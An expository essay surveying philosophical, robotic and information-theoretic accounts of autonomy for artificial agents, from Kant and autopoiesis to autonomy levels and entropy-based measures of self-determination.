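# What autonomy means for artificial agents: independence, agency and norms

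## What autonomy, agency, teleology and normativity mean

Autonomy means self-rule, from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and people now apply the word to regions, patients, cars and living cells. Engineers who call a machine autonomous usually mean that it runs without an operator. Moral philosophers usually mean that a person lives by reasons of their own, and some biologists mean that a system builds and maintains itself. A thing can have any one of these properties without the others, so people who disagree about whether a robot is autonomous often have different properties in mind.

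### From self-governing cities to unattended machines

The Greeks used "autonomy" as a political term. According to Andrews Reath's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a city-state had autonomy if it had the authority to enact its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power. In at least one early exception, noted in the short reference article *Autonomy* (2001), Sophocles has his chorus apply the word to a person, Antigone. Renaissance and early modern writers revived the political sense and, according to *Stoic Autonomy* (2003), also applied it to the dispute over whether the reformed churches were independent of Rome.

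A city with autonomy both made its laws and kept them. A conquered city that kept excellent order under its conqueror's laws would have self-regulation (keeping to a rule by one's own activity) without self-legislation (making the rule oneself). This difference matters for machines because many of them are very good at keeping to rules they had no part in making.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in 1762 that freedom is obedience to a law one has prescribed for oneself, though he meant a law made by the whole body of citizens. Immanuel Kant made each individual the lawmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares the autonomous person to a self-governing state. An occupied country lacks autonomy because its laws express the will of outsiders, and a person is free when the principles that bind them come from their own will. Kant called the opposite condition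 heteronomy, rule by something other than oneself. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes, he placed even a person's own inclinations and emotions outside the self-governing will, so in his view someone who tells the truth only to protect their reputation is acting heteronomously.

Most philosophers today use a less demanding concept of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, from personal autonomy, which a person can exercise in any part of life. It identifies two components of self-rule: choices free of manipulation by others, and the capacity to rule oneself.

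Applying "autonomy" to machines is a little odd, given that "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, note this origin and explain that robots are called "autonomous" because they deal with their surroundings without remote control. This usage keeps the "self" in the word's meaning but nearly drops the "law", since knowing that a robot runs without remote control doesn't tell us who decided what it should do. Funk and Coeckelbergh therefore want to separate the descriptive usage, which reports what a technical system does, from the normative one, which concerns how people ought to live together. They worry that readers move from the description to the ideal without noticing.

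### Automatic and autonomous

A dishwasher is automatic because it carries out a fixed routine unaided, whether or not there are dishes in it. Autonomy, even in the modest technical sense, requires something more, and Funk and Coeckelbergh offer a usable account of what. They arrange tools in six forms according to how much of the energy, movement and control comes from the tool and how much from a human body.

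A person using a hand axe supplies everything. Machines and automats, such as weaving machines and excavators, bring their own energy and some routine, but a person still sets the aim, watches the work and solves any problem outside the routine. Embedded technical autonomy, as the paper calls it, begins when the tool takes over part of that problem-solving, as when a social robot replies to a sentence nobody planned for. People still decide what the robot is for. In technical semi-autonomy, the system also sets some aims within its own operation, under human monitoring, as when a robot registers how often its user forgets the door key and starts memory games with him. The paper treats the last form, total autonomy, as science fiction.

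On this scheme, a machine is autonomous rather than automatic to the degree that it can handle situations its routine does not cover. This is a rather low standard, since a machine can meet it even if every purpose it serves is somebody else's.

### Agency, teleology and normativity

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing things. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero gives the example of being knocked to the ground by a gust of wind, which happens to you, and getting up again, which is something you do. He does not give a strict definition because the quick ones fail. For example, defining agency as "making something happen" would include vinegar curdling milk.

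The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the same range of meanings. In a very broad sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change. In the narrower sense usual among philosophers, agency is the performance of intentional actions, commonly explained by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues described an intermediate sense in 2009, which they called minimal agency. It requires a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm, and they think bacteria meet this definition.

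Nearly all of these accounts involve goals, and Ferrero describes how an agent pursuing one behaves. It moves towards the goal, adjusts when something gets in the way, and stops once it arrives. He also recognises the difficulty that a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom however often someone nudges it, yet hardly anyone wants to say that the marble has a goal. He leaves open whether outward behaviour can ever be enough to show that something is pursuing a goal, or whether it must also represent the goal internally.

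Teleology is explanation by goals or purposes. The heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but only pumping is its function. *Function and Teleology* uses this example to examine what separates a function from a mere effect. One answer it considers is that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. This also fits artefacts, since cars have windscreen wipers because wipers can clear water. Biologists constantly use teleological notions, and *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised 2026) reports that the life sciences are widely thought to be unable to do without them. However, explaining the wipers involves a designer who wanted dry windscreens, while explaining the heart involves no designer.

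Normativity is the existence of a standard by which a state or action counts as right or wrong, or as a success or failure. A dog that jumps for a ball and misses has failed, but the ball has not failed at anything by falling to the ground. The standard need not be moral, and it need not belong to the thing it applies to. Wipers that smear the glass are bad by the driver's standard, but the smear makes no difference to the wipers.

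### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Artificial life is the field that studies living things by building or simulating systems that resemble them. "Autonomous agents" are among its main products, but Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, found no agreed definition of autonomy there or in the cognitive sciences. Some researchers meant that a robot could finish a task by itself. Others meant self-organisation, a life cycle driven by thermodynamic work, or the way an organism makes itself into a distinct individual. All these uses involved some idea of self-governance, but that idea was too vague for researchers to judge whether the field's robots had become more autonomous since its first European conference, more than ten years earlier.

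The three reviewers grouped the definitions by the aspect of a system each one focuses on. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system does, and the reviewers found three versions.

The first version of autonomy is working without intervention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the word for untethered robots, which carry their power and computing on board. Rolf Pfeifer set a stricter requirement, that a robot function with no human intervention, supervision or instruction. The loosest usage includes even a remotely controlled Mars explorer. This version allows a robot whose every movement a programmer wrote in advance. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano objected that such a robot is hardly autonomous, because the experimenter largely dictates its behaviour.

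Other definitions require the pursuit of goals. Randall Beer's covers any embodied system designed to satisfy "internal or external goals by its own actions" over a long interaction with its environment. Because the goals can be external, this includes systems that pursue goals set by someone else. Froese and colleagues advise reading most of this talk of goals as loose metaphor. They have a good example in Stan Franklin, who defines an autonomous agent as a creature that furthers its own agenda and counts a thermostat as one.

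A third group looks for robust and flexible behaviour. Tim Smithers wanted systems that carry out tasks reliably in real environments. The reviewers see this mainly as a practical response to the problems of older symbolic AI, and only sometimes as a philosophical commitment.

A system has constitutive autonomy if it is organised so that its own processes produce and maintain it. The idea comes from the theoretical biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s called such self-production autopoiesis. In a living cell, chemical reactions make the components, including the membrane, and those components keep the reactions going and separate the cell from its surroundings. Varela later extended the idea to systems that need not produce anything physical but have operational closure, meaning that each process depends on others in the same network. Robots don't meet this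 condition, however skilled they are, because their continued existence as units doesn't depend on what they do. Varela thought that people could in principle build a system that meets it. Researchers have tried in simulations and in the chemistry laboratory, though several theorists deny that a simulation could have constitutive autonomy.

Froese and colleagues are dissatisfied with both families of definition. Behavioural definitions cover animals and machines alike, but so many things meet them easily that the concept risks becoming meaningless. The constitutive definition is far more precise, but it excludes almost every artefact, including most of those that artificial-life researchers build to study autonomy.

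They propose treating the two as separate dimensions, so that a system can be high on one and low on the other. Behavioural autonomy clearly comes in degrees. Constitutive autonomy is harder to grade. Varela insisted that a system either is autopoietic or is not, whereas Mark Bickhard allowed degrees in how far a system actively contributes to its own persistence. The question about progress then has a separate answer for each dimension. The robots of 2007 were more behaviourally autonomous than their predecessors, but most of the research had not addressed constitutive autonomy at all.

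Treating these as two dimensions of autonomy makes the debate clearer, but it is less obvious that it resolves the opposition, as the reviewers claim. Two dimensions of one thing should share more than a name. Froese and colleagues suggest that both are aspects of life, but they concede that nobody has yet worked out exactly how an organism's self-production affects its behaviour. And if life is what unites the two, their account gives no reason to accept the second dimension to someone who doubts that machines must resemble organisms to govern themselves.

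### Six test cases

Definitions of autonomy are easier to judge against particular things. The six below range from a switch to a person.

| Case | What it does | Who or what sets the target | What keeps it in working order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it | Whoever turns the dial | Mains power and the householder |
| Remotely driven rover | Moves and takes samples as each command arrives by radio | Its operators | Its own power supply and its operators |
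| Robot vacuum | Cleans a floor, steers round furniture, returns to its dock when the battery runs low | Manufacturer and owner | It recharges itself; the owner pays for power and repairs |
| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | Swims in short runs and turns less often while the sugar is getting stronger | Disputed; on some accounts, its own need to stay alive | Its own metabolism |
| Adult human | Makes plans, gives reasons for them, sometimes changes them | Largely the person, under many influences | Metabolism, with help from other people |
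| Language-model agent that writes software | Reads files, writes code, runs tests and revises, with a language model choosing each step | The user's request, plus the developer's training and instructions | Servers that a company runs |

Of the six cases, only the adult human is not open to argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy, any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, so a definition that leaves them out is wrong.

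Both complaints from the 2007 review apply here. If working without intervention is enough for autonomy, the thermostat, the vacuum, the bacterium and the human all qualify, and so does the software agent while its task lasts. Only the rover fails, and the loosest engineering usage would include even that. Beer's definition requires an *embodied* system, so it may exclude the software agent for a reason unrelated to how independently it works. The bacterium and the human pass the constitutive test, but all four artefacts fail it. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the rover, which waits for every command, from an agent that may take hundreds of steps between human instructions.

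One remaining question is whether autonomy is the same as agency. A conscript who marches on orders is doing something, but someone else has decided what he does. Ferrero finds such cases hard to classify, because another person's authority constrains the conscript's agency without bypassing it. If the conscript acts but does not govern himself, autonomy and agency differ. On a definition like Beer's, by contrast, the word "autonomous" adds very little to "agent".

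The other question is whether autonomy requires a system to have its own purposes or norms. The thermostat can miss its target and the software agent can fail its tests, but in each case people supplied the standard. Philosophers call a goal supplied from outside derived, and contrast it with an intrinsic goal, which a system has because of what it is. If derived goals are enough, a machine's autonomy depends on how well and how independently it pursues whatever goals it has. If autonomy requires intrinsic goals, a machine with only derived ones is not autonomous, however well it performs.

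## Autonomy as independence from outside control

Many engineers define autonomy without considering whose goals a machine pursues. They consider a machine more autonomous the less people have to do to keep it going, and fully autonomous if nobody has to do anything. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, surveyed definitions and scales from robotics and found that they varied a good deal, but nearly all tied autonomy to independence from humans. For example, a NASA definition from before 1990 described autonomy as the ability to function as an independent unit over an extended period. Pianca and Santucci describe the usual view of autonomy as a gradual emancipation from automation, but they think this view is wrong.

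The definitions that Froese and colleagues collected from Rodney Brooks and Rolf Pfeifer treat autonomy as independence from outside control. For software, Jennings and Wooldridge acknowledge that autonomy is hard to define and use a working definition: an autonomous system can act without the direct intervention of humans or other agents, and has control over its own actions and internal state.

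These definitions require independence from different things. Brooks requires the machine to operate without a cable, Pfeifer without a person controlling it, and Jennings and Wooldridge without help from people or other programs. Jennings and Wooldridge also require the agent to have control over its own actions, which is an ability rather than independence from something.

### How roboticists use the word

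Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, examined what human-robot interaction researchers mean by autonomy. They searched two conferences and two journals for papers with a word beginning "auton-" in the title, abstract or keywords, up to the end of July 2023. After dropping 262 short items, such as extended abstracts and videos, they had 500 papers. Four researchers classified 40 of these together until they agreed on a procedure. One researcher then classified the other 460, asking the others about doubtful cases.

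Of the 500 papers, 238 used "autonomous" only as a label, as in "autonomous social robot", without indicating what it meant. Another 27 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work or discussed only human autonomy. The remaining 235 contained a definition, which the reviewers had to infer in 137 cases. The reviewers sorted the definitions into six forms, and a paper could count under more than one.

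| Form | What it measures | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator does while the robot runs | A robot vacuum cleaning its area unaided | 178 |
| Shared | How far operator and robot both steer towards a goal | A robot arm picks items off a shelf while a person sets its speed and direction | 49 |
| Cognitive | How much the robot reasons, decides or learns | A robot that makes ethical choices | 34 |
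| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified beforehand | A robot that gets only a destination and finds its own path | 18 |
| Physical | How much physical action it takes, including how freely it moves and how long it runs without outside charging | A drone that recharges itself | 4 |
| Intentional | How far it works towards a goal that it represents internally | A game-playing robot that picks moves to improve its chance of winning | 3 |

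About three-quarters of the papers with a definition therefore used the operational one. The smaller counts are less reliable, because the team developed the categories as they went and one reader classified most of the papers. Only three papers were classed under intentional autonomy, which is closer to a proposal by Kim and colleagues than to an established usage. They also assume that in papers that used "autonomous" only as a label, the word referred to operational autonomy, if to anything. This is a guess, though it seems likely for "autonomous vehicle".

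Findings can look contradictory because studies use "autonomy" in different senses. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted a robot more as its autonomy increased, and another in which they trusted it less. The first seems to have varied how much a human intervened, and the second how capable the robot's mind appeared, so both results may well be right.

Kim and colleagues also reject an assumption built into many older scales, that if the human does 90 per cent of the work, the robot must be doing 10. An operator may be busy directing a drone swarm while the drones are busy too. Another robot may wander at random, with no operator and no goal. A scale that measures only human involvement rates the wandering robot as far more autonomous than the swarm.

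### Independent of whom, and in which respect

Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, noticed a problem with Jennings and Wooldridge's definition. No human controls all of their own actions, let alone their whole internal state, yet nobody seriously doubts that people have some autonomy. He thinks the paradox arises from calling the whole agent autonomous when it is autonomous only in some respect.

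Among the accounts he reviews, the one by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone has the most useful form. They treat autonomy as a relation between three things: an agent X is autonomous *from* Y *about* B. In their version, Y is another agent and B is a goal. If Y can also be a thing, and B any aspect of what X does, the formula covers most of what engineers have meant by independence. "The robot is autonomous" is therefore incomplete, like "the house is near", because it leaves out what the robot is autonomous from and about.

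When Y is the operator, the robot vacuum is autonomous and the remotely driven rover is not. But B also affects the answer. Michael Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. It had no automatic emergency braking because the engineers feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. The car steered independently of its safety driver but depended on the driver in an emergency, so neither "autonomous" nor "not autonomous" describes it well.

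Independence from an operator doesn't imply independence in power supply. The rover carries its own power supply, whereas the software agent works without an operator but does nothing to keep its servers running. Every system needs energy from outside, including the bacterium, which lives on the sugar it swims towards. Systems differ in whether they get that energy themselves or rely on someone to supply it. By that standard, the vacuum is partly independent, since it drives itself to the dock but its owner pays for the electricity.

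A machine's independence from its designer's instructions depends on how much the designer specified before it was switched on. A programmer can write "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre", or can name a destination and let the robot find a route. Pianca and Santucci arrange machine learning methods in a similar way. In supervised learning, people supply the task and labelled examples of correct answers. In unsupervised learning, they supply only the data. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, and the agent discovers by trial and error how to earn the reward. Robots with "intrinsic motivations" are given a vaguer goal, such as seeking novelty, and choose their own tasks in pursuit of it. At each step people determine less of the machine's behaviour, although someone still chose its ultimate goal.

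Finally, Y can be the environment. This kind of independence can be measured numerically, but hardly anyone wants it to be complete. A robot vacuum whose path didn't depend on the furniture would work less well, and most people would say it was less autonomous. This is a problem for the idea that autonomy is simply freedom from outside influence.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

"Independent" can mean that a machine is able to manage without someone or that it is allowed to. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), call the ability "self-sufficiency" and the freedom from outside control "self-directedness". Their example is the early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA let them. A large team of engineers micromanaged the rovers because a mistake on Mars would have been very expensive.

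They describe what goes wrong with each combination. A machine with little of either quality is a burden to its operators. One that can manage alone but isn't allowed to, like those rovers, is a case of under-reliance. If people let a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle, they have over-trusted it. A machine with a lot of both qualities can still cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing or can't redirect it when something goes wrong.

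A machine's self-directedness can change while the machine itself stays the same. NASA could have made a rover more self-directed by instructing its engineers to control it less. One user may require a software agent to ask before every command, while another lets the same program run all night without asking. Bradshaw and colleagues state that only people decide how much authority to delegate. Improving a machine's self-sufficiency, by contrast, takes engineering.

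Self-sufficiency also depends on the task and the setting. A household thermostat does its small job very well but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A US Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, depends on his team for much of what he does, and the team depends on the rest of the navy. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, since no machine or person can perform competently in every situation.

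### Wheeler on control

Wheeler thinks control defines machine autonomy. He points to the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. To govern a machine is to control it, so a self-governing machine controls itself, or some relevant part of what it does.

Wheeler has two arguments, and the negative one starts from the idea that a thing without autonomy is controlled by outside forces instead of controlling its own behaviour. He calls this a first approximation and borrows several refinements from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A thing can be in control without controlling every cause that acts on it. A skilled footballer, for example, can't control the wind but may use it to bend a free kick into the goal. A thing can also keep its autonomy when someone manipulates its surroundings to get a predictable response. On this view, a biologist who lures a bacterium across a dish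 with sugar hasn't shown that the bacterium has no control over its swimming.

This explains how an agent can respond to its environment without being controlled by it. The vacuum responds to the furniture, but its own mechanism turns that response into a path around the table leg. It also shows why independence isn't enough for autonomy. A car with a jammed steering wheel and a sleeping driver is free of its operator, but nothing is controlling it, including the car itself.

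Wheeler argues that control has several aspects, that these come in degrees, and that machines can have them. He takes three aspects from a 1996 paper by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence. The first is how far a system's past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. The second is how far those mechanisms arose within the system, as when simulated birds that follow three local rules form a flock nobody planned. The third is how far the system can reflect on its mechanisms and change them. Wheeler treats these as the axes of an "autonomy space", in which a system is more autonomous the higher it scores. The thermostat scores at or near zero on all three. Wheeler adds that self-organisation can't be enough for autonomy by itself, since some chemical reactions self-organise.

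Wheeler doesn't think Boden's axes extend to what he calls full autonomy, which would require a machine to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. A system has a milder form of autonomy when people cede significant control to it in some domain, as they do with a self-driving car. Wheeler says the car would not be autonomous in any reasonable sense if it had to consult a human before each classification or manoeuvre.

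He places mild and full autonomy on a single path, with mild autonomy near the start. I doubt his argument supports this, because ceding control is something people do, whereas Boden's axes describe what is inside the machine.

People can hand over a great deal of control to a machine that has almost no control over itself. Those who lay a landmine, for example, leave a decision about life and death to it, yet it would score close to zero on all of Boden's axes.

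### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have mostly graded autonomy by what people hand over to the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz point out in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that these levels specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the machine's behaviour, and assume the machine is capable. In Bradshaw's terms, the levels grade self-directedness. Similar scales followed for unmanned vehicles, surgical robots and cars.

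Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the scale for cars to AI agents in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which usually comes from a principal, the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. Their levels run as follows:

- **A.0:** the system can act only as the principal dictates.
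- **A.1:** it can do a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- **A.2:** it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take over.
- **A.3:** it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
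- **A.5:** it does all tasks without oversight or control.

Going by this wording, the six test cases come out roughly like this.

| Case | Level | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A.1 or A.5 | Whether "all tasks" means heating a house or only working a switch |
| Remotely driven rover | A.0 | It acts only on command |
| Robot vacuum | A.4 | The owner steps in when it gets stuck |
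| Bacterium | None | It has no principal |
| Adult human | None in private life; often A.3 or A.4 at work | Whether anyone is entitled to direct them |
| Language-model agent that writes software | A.2 to A.4 | How often the user makes it stop for approval |

The thermostat can rank near the bottom of the scale or at the very top, depending on how one lists its tasks. The bacterium doesn't fit on the scale at all. Rating it A.5 would be strange because it never had a principal to become independent of, so the scale makes sense only for things that work for somebody.

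In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving up the debate over levels of autonomy. It argued that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and that each may divide the work between human and computer differently. Bradshaw and colleagues agree, and add that the levels can't always be put in order. A machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness, so it isn't clear which level it would be at.

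Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still want levels because, without them, regulators might impose the same rules on a program that executes a fixed workflow and on one that decides its own course of action. The two positions are compatible, since a level can usefully record who has to watch a system and when, as long as nobody mistakes it for a quantity inside the machine.

### The wind-up toy

Independence from outside control alone seems too broad a definition of autonomy to be useful. A wind-up toy would meet it, because the toy walks across a table with no operator, cable or further instructions.

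Goodrich and colleagues are willing to accept simple cases and then say what is unimpressive about them. They start with every course of events that a robot's algorithm could bring about within a time limit, which they call its behaviour potential. The courses of events that reach a goal make up its success potential. Dividing the size of the second set by the size of the first gives what they call fulfilment:

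fulfilment = |success potential| / |behaviour potential|

A fulfilment of one means the robot succeeds from any starting point without help. For example, a thermostat attached to a strong enough air conditioner scores one if its goal is to bring a room down to a set temperature within twenty minutes. But its behaviour potential is tiny because it can't do much.

They also simulated a robot that had to cross a walled grid from one corner to the opposite one. In one version, its moves went in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time. The best policy kept it near its starting corner, because it was too likely to hit a wall in the narrow passages ahead. In the other version, its moves went as intended 90 per cent of the time, the time limit was longer and future rewards had more weight. Fulfilment was high in that version. No operator intervened in either version, so both would have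 scored the same on a measure of autonomy based only on supervision.

This is a good reply, but it excludes the toy by adding a goal to the definition, because independence alone doesn't exclude it. The toy has no fulfilment score until someone decides what would count as its success. Kim and colleagues similarly add a goal when they deny the wandering robot intentional autonomy because it has no internal representation of one.

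### The unsupervised script

Nolfi and Floreano's objection about the fully scripted robot holds against any definition of autonomy that requires only a lack of supervision. Pianca and Santucci answer that such a robot is automatic, like a driverless underground train that runs through fixed sequences without anyone's help. In their view, an autonomous machine can learn and can use what it has learned to choose its actions. In terms of the three-place relation, the train is independent of an operator but dependent on its designer's instructions. The objection has force because such a definition doesn't specify whom the machine must be independent of.

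It is harder to say how much independence from the designer is enough. Kim and colleagues consider measuring it by the number of "if" statements in a robot's code, or by the variety of environments it can run in, but concede that on any such measure the program still determines what the robot does in a given context. One possible way around this is to add chance, as Sanchis did in a software agent that travelled between Linux computers, collecting the names of logged-in users. One part used fixed rules to choose how to travel. Another part then randomly selected whether to keep that choice, jump to a random computer or stop. Sanchis argues that the random part protects the agent from recurring forms of command, while the rule-based part keeps its behaviour coherent.

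The random draw makes the agent harder to steer but gives it no more control over itself. Wheeler mentions tennis players who spin a racquet to decide who serves. Their use of randomness expresses self-control because they choose it, whereas Sanchis's agent has no such choice. Boden's question about past experience is a better test than unpredictability. A robot that has learned its way round a particular house behaves as it does partly because of what happened to it, and its designer couldn't have written that part of its behaviour in advance.

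### Learning from other people

Pianca and Santucci have a more fundamental objection, which is that independence is the wrong ideal for any robot that lives among people. Such a robot must behave acceptably, but its designers can't simply install a complete list of rules. Rules conflict and vary between cultures, and people often notice a tacit rule only when someone breaks it. A robot with a rule for every occasion would also be highly predictable, which on their account would make it automatic rather than autonomous. It therefore has to learn many norms from the people around it, which it can do only while it depends on them.

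Some researchers conclude that artificial autonomy rests on interdependence. The robot depends on humans for its moral education, and humans depend on the robot's ability to adapt to new tasks. Designers would still build in a few fixed prohibitions, such as one against harming sentient beings, and the robot would learn the rest through experience. People would supervise it less as it learned, but would never stop entirely. Bradshaw and colleagues offer some support for this view with a point about teamwork. They suggest that little could be more troublesome to a busy team than a colleague who does every task well alone but can't coordinate with anyone.

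The argument succeeds against total independence. It is weaker against the three-place account, because a robot can depend on people to *learn* a norm and later follow it without their help, much as children learn to speak from their parents and can then speak without them. Pianca and Santucci expect the robot to become increasingly independent as it learns. They also define independence as the refusal of nearly all bonds and rules, which is far more than Jennings and Wooldridge required.

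Interdependence is untested as a design. Pianca and Santucci report no robot that has acquired its norms this way, and they note that most work on intrinsically motivated robots is done with no humans present. They also acknowledge that people make mistakes and sometimes hurt others on purpose, so a robot that learns from the people around it could learn the wrong things.

One can measure autonomy by independence without wanting more of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use such a measure but argue against aiming for A.5, because the principal would lose control. They make an exception only for a system whose effects are wholly contained and whose capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited.

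## Measuring how far a system determines itself

A system can be free of outside control without controlling itself, and several researchers have tried to express the difference as a number. They compare how much a system's surroundings and its own present state influence what it does next. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) made what they called a tentative proposal and remarked that such measures were surprisingly rare.

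The proposal uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about an outcome in bits, given by −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the possible results. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has zero. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X on average, or H(X) − H(X|Y), where the bar means "given". It is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals H(X) if Y determines X.

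### Three one-bit systems

Let S be a system's present state, S' its next state and E the present state of its environment. In its simplest form, the measure is the information that S provides about S' to someone who already knows E:

A = I(S';S|E) = H(S'|E) − H(S'|S,E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next move when an observer knows only the environment. The second is the uncertainty when the observer also knows the system's state. Three systems that each hold a single bit illustrate this. Each has an environment that produces a random bit at every step and is unaffected by the system.

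| System | What it does at each step | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given its own state too | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Takes the environment's present value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | Lands at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | Switches between 0 and 1, starting phase unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, identifies two ideas behind the measure: non-heteronomy, or freedom from external control, and self-determination. Each is too weak alone. A test for non-heteronomy would pass both the clock and the coin, because the environment controls neither. A test for determinism alone would pass the copier, even though the environment fully determines its next state. Only the clock's next state is determined by its own current state and not by the environment.

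The random draw in Sanchis's software agent does not raise the agent's score on this measure, because a purely random draw adds the same uncertainty to both terms.

The clock's score also depends on the observer's ignorance. Someone who knew its starting phase could predict every tick without looking at it, so the first term, and therefore the score, would be zero.

### The environment's past

A system can seem to determine itself when it is only storing what its environment did earlier. Most thermostats switch the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between the two, the heating stays as it was, so the thermostat's own state helps to predict what it will do, and the thermostat scores above zero. But an observer with a long enough record of the temperature could work out whether the heating was on, and the score would fall to zero.

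The full measure therefore takes account of the environment's history. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, give its exact form, in which n is the time step and m is the number of earlier environmental states included:

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁;Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

The simple version is the case m = 0. The one-bit clock has the same score for every m, because its environment never influenced its phase.

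### Systems that act on their surroundings

Bertschinger and colleagues say that this measure works well when the system can't influence its environment at all. If it can, the measure may attribute to the environment what the system itself caused. Suppose the clock controls a lamp, whose next state is always the clock's present state. The lamp is then always in the opposite state to the clock, so the clock's next state can be predicted from the lamp. Gaining control of the lamp therefore lowers the clock's score from 1 to 0. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment and using A* = I(S';S), which gives this clock 1 bit.

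This does not settle the matter, because an observer cannot always tell which way the control runs. Suppose the lamp alternates by itself and a copier follows it. After the first step, the record is the same as when the device controls the lamp, with both alternating and always in opposite states. A is 0 and A* is 1 in both arrangements, even though the lamp is now in control.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, show where the ambiguity comes from. The information that system and environment together provide about the system's next state can be divided in two ways:

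I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E)

Some of this information is available from either source. This shared part counts as the system's contribution under A* and as the environment's under A, and observation cannot show which is right.

An experiment can distinguish the clock from the copier. Forcing the clock into the other state changes its next state too, but forcing the copier doesn't, because the copier still follows the lamp. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore defined a "causal" version of their measure for systems whose internal workings are known. Bourrat, in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, also criticizes the measures of Krakauer and colleagues for capturing association and not causation, and derives a causal replacement.

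Even the causal version is problematic when system and environment act jointly. A push-button lamp changes state if someone presses the button and otherwise stays as it is. With random presses, neither the lamp's current state nor the button alone helps predict the lamp's next state, but together they determine it. A is therefore 1 bit and A* is 0. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that nobody can attribute such an effect to the system or the environment alone.

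Later researchers have tried to separate the shared, joint and unique contributions with a method called partial information decomposition. A is the system's unique contribution plus the joint contribution, and A* is the unique contribution plus the shared one. Several competing formulas exist for calculating these contributions. *Towards a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via integrated information decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) extends this work with a framework that handles several future variables at once.

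### Seth's measure

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, took a different route, through the errors that people make in forecasting. One series of measurements is said to Granger-cause another if its past improves predictions of the other. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, applied the idea to a system's effect on itself. An analyst predicts the system's next value from the environment's past alone, then again with the system's own past added. "G-autonomy" is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

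G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's own past / error variance with it)

If the variances are 4 and 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. A fair coin scores ln 1, which is zero, because its past doesn't improve the prediction.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that Granger causality matches an information-theoretic measure of one system's influence on another when the variables follow bell curves. The same arithmetic applies to a system's influence on itself. If the variables follow bell curves and both measures use the same histories, the information measure is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so the ratio of 4 to 1 gives exactly one bit, the same score as the one-bit clock.

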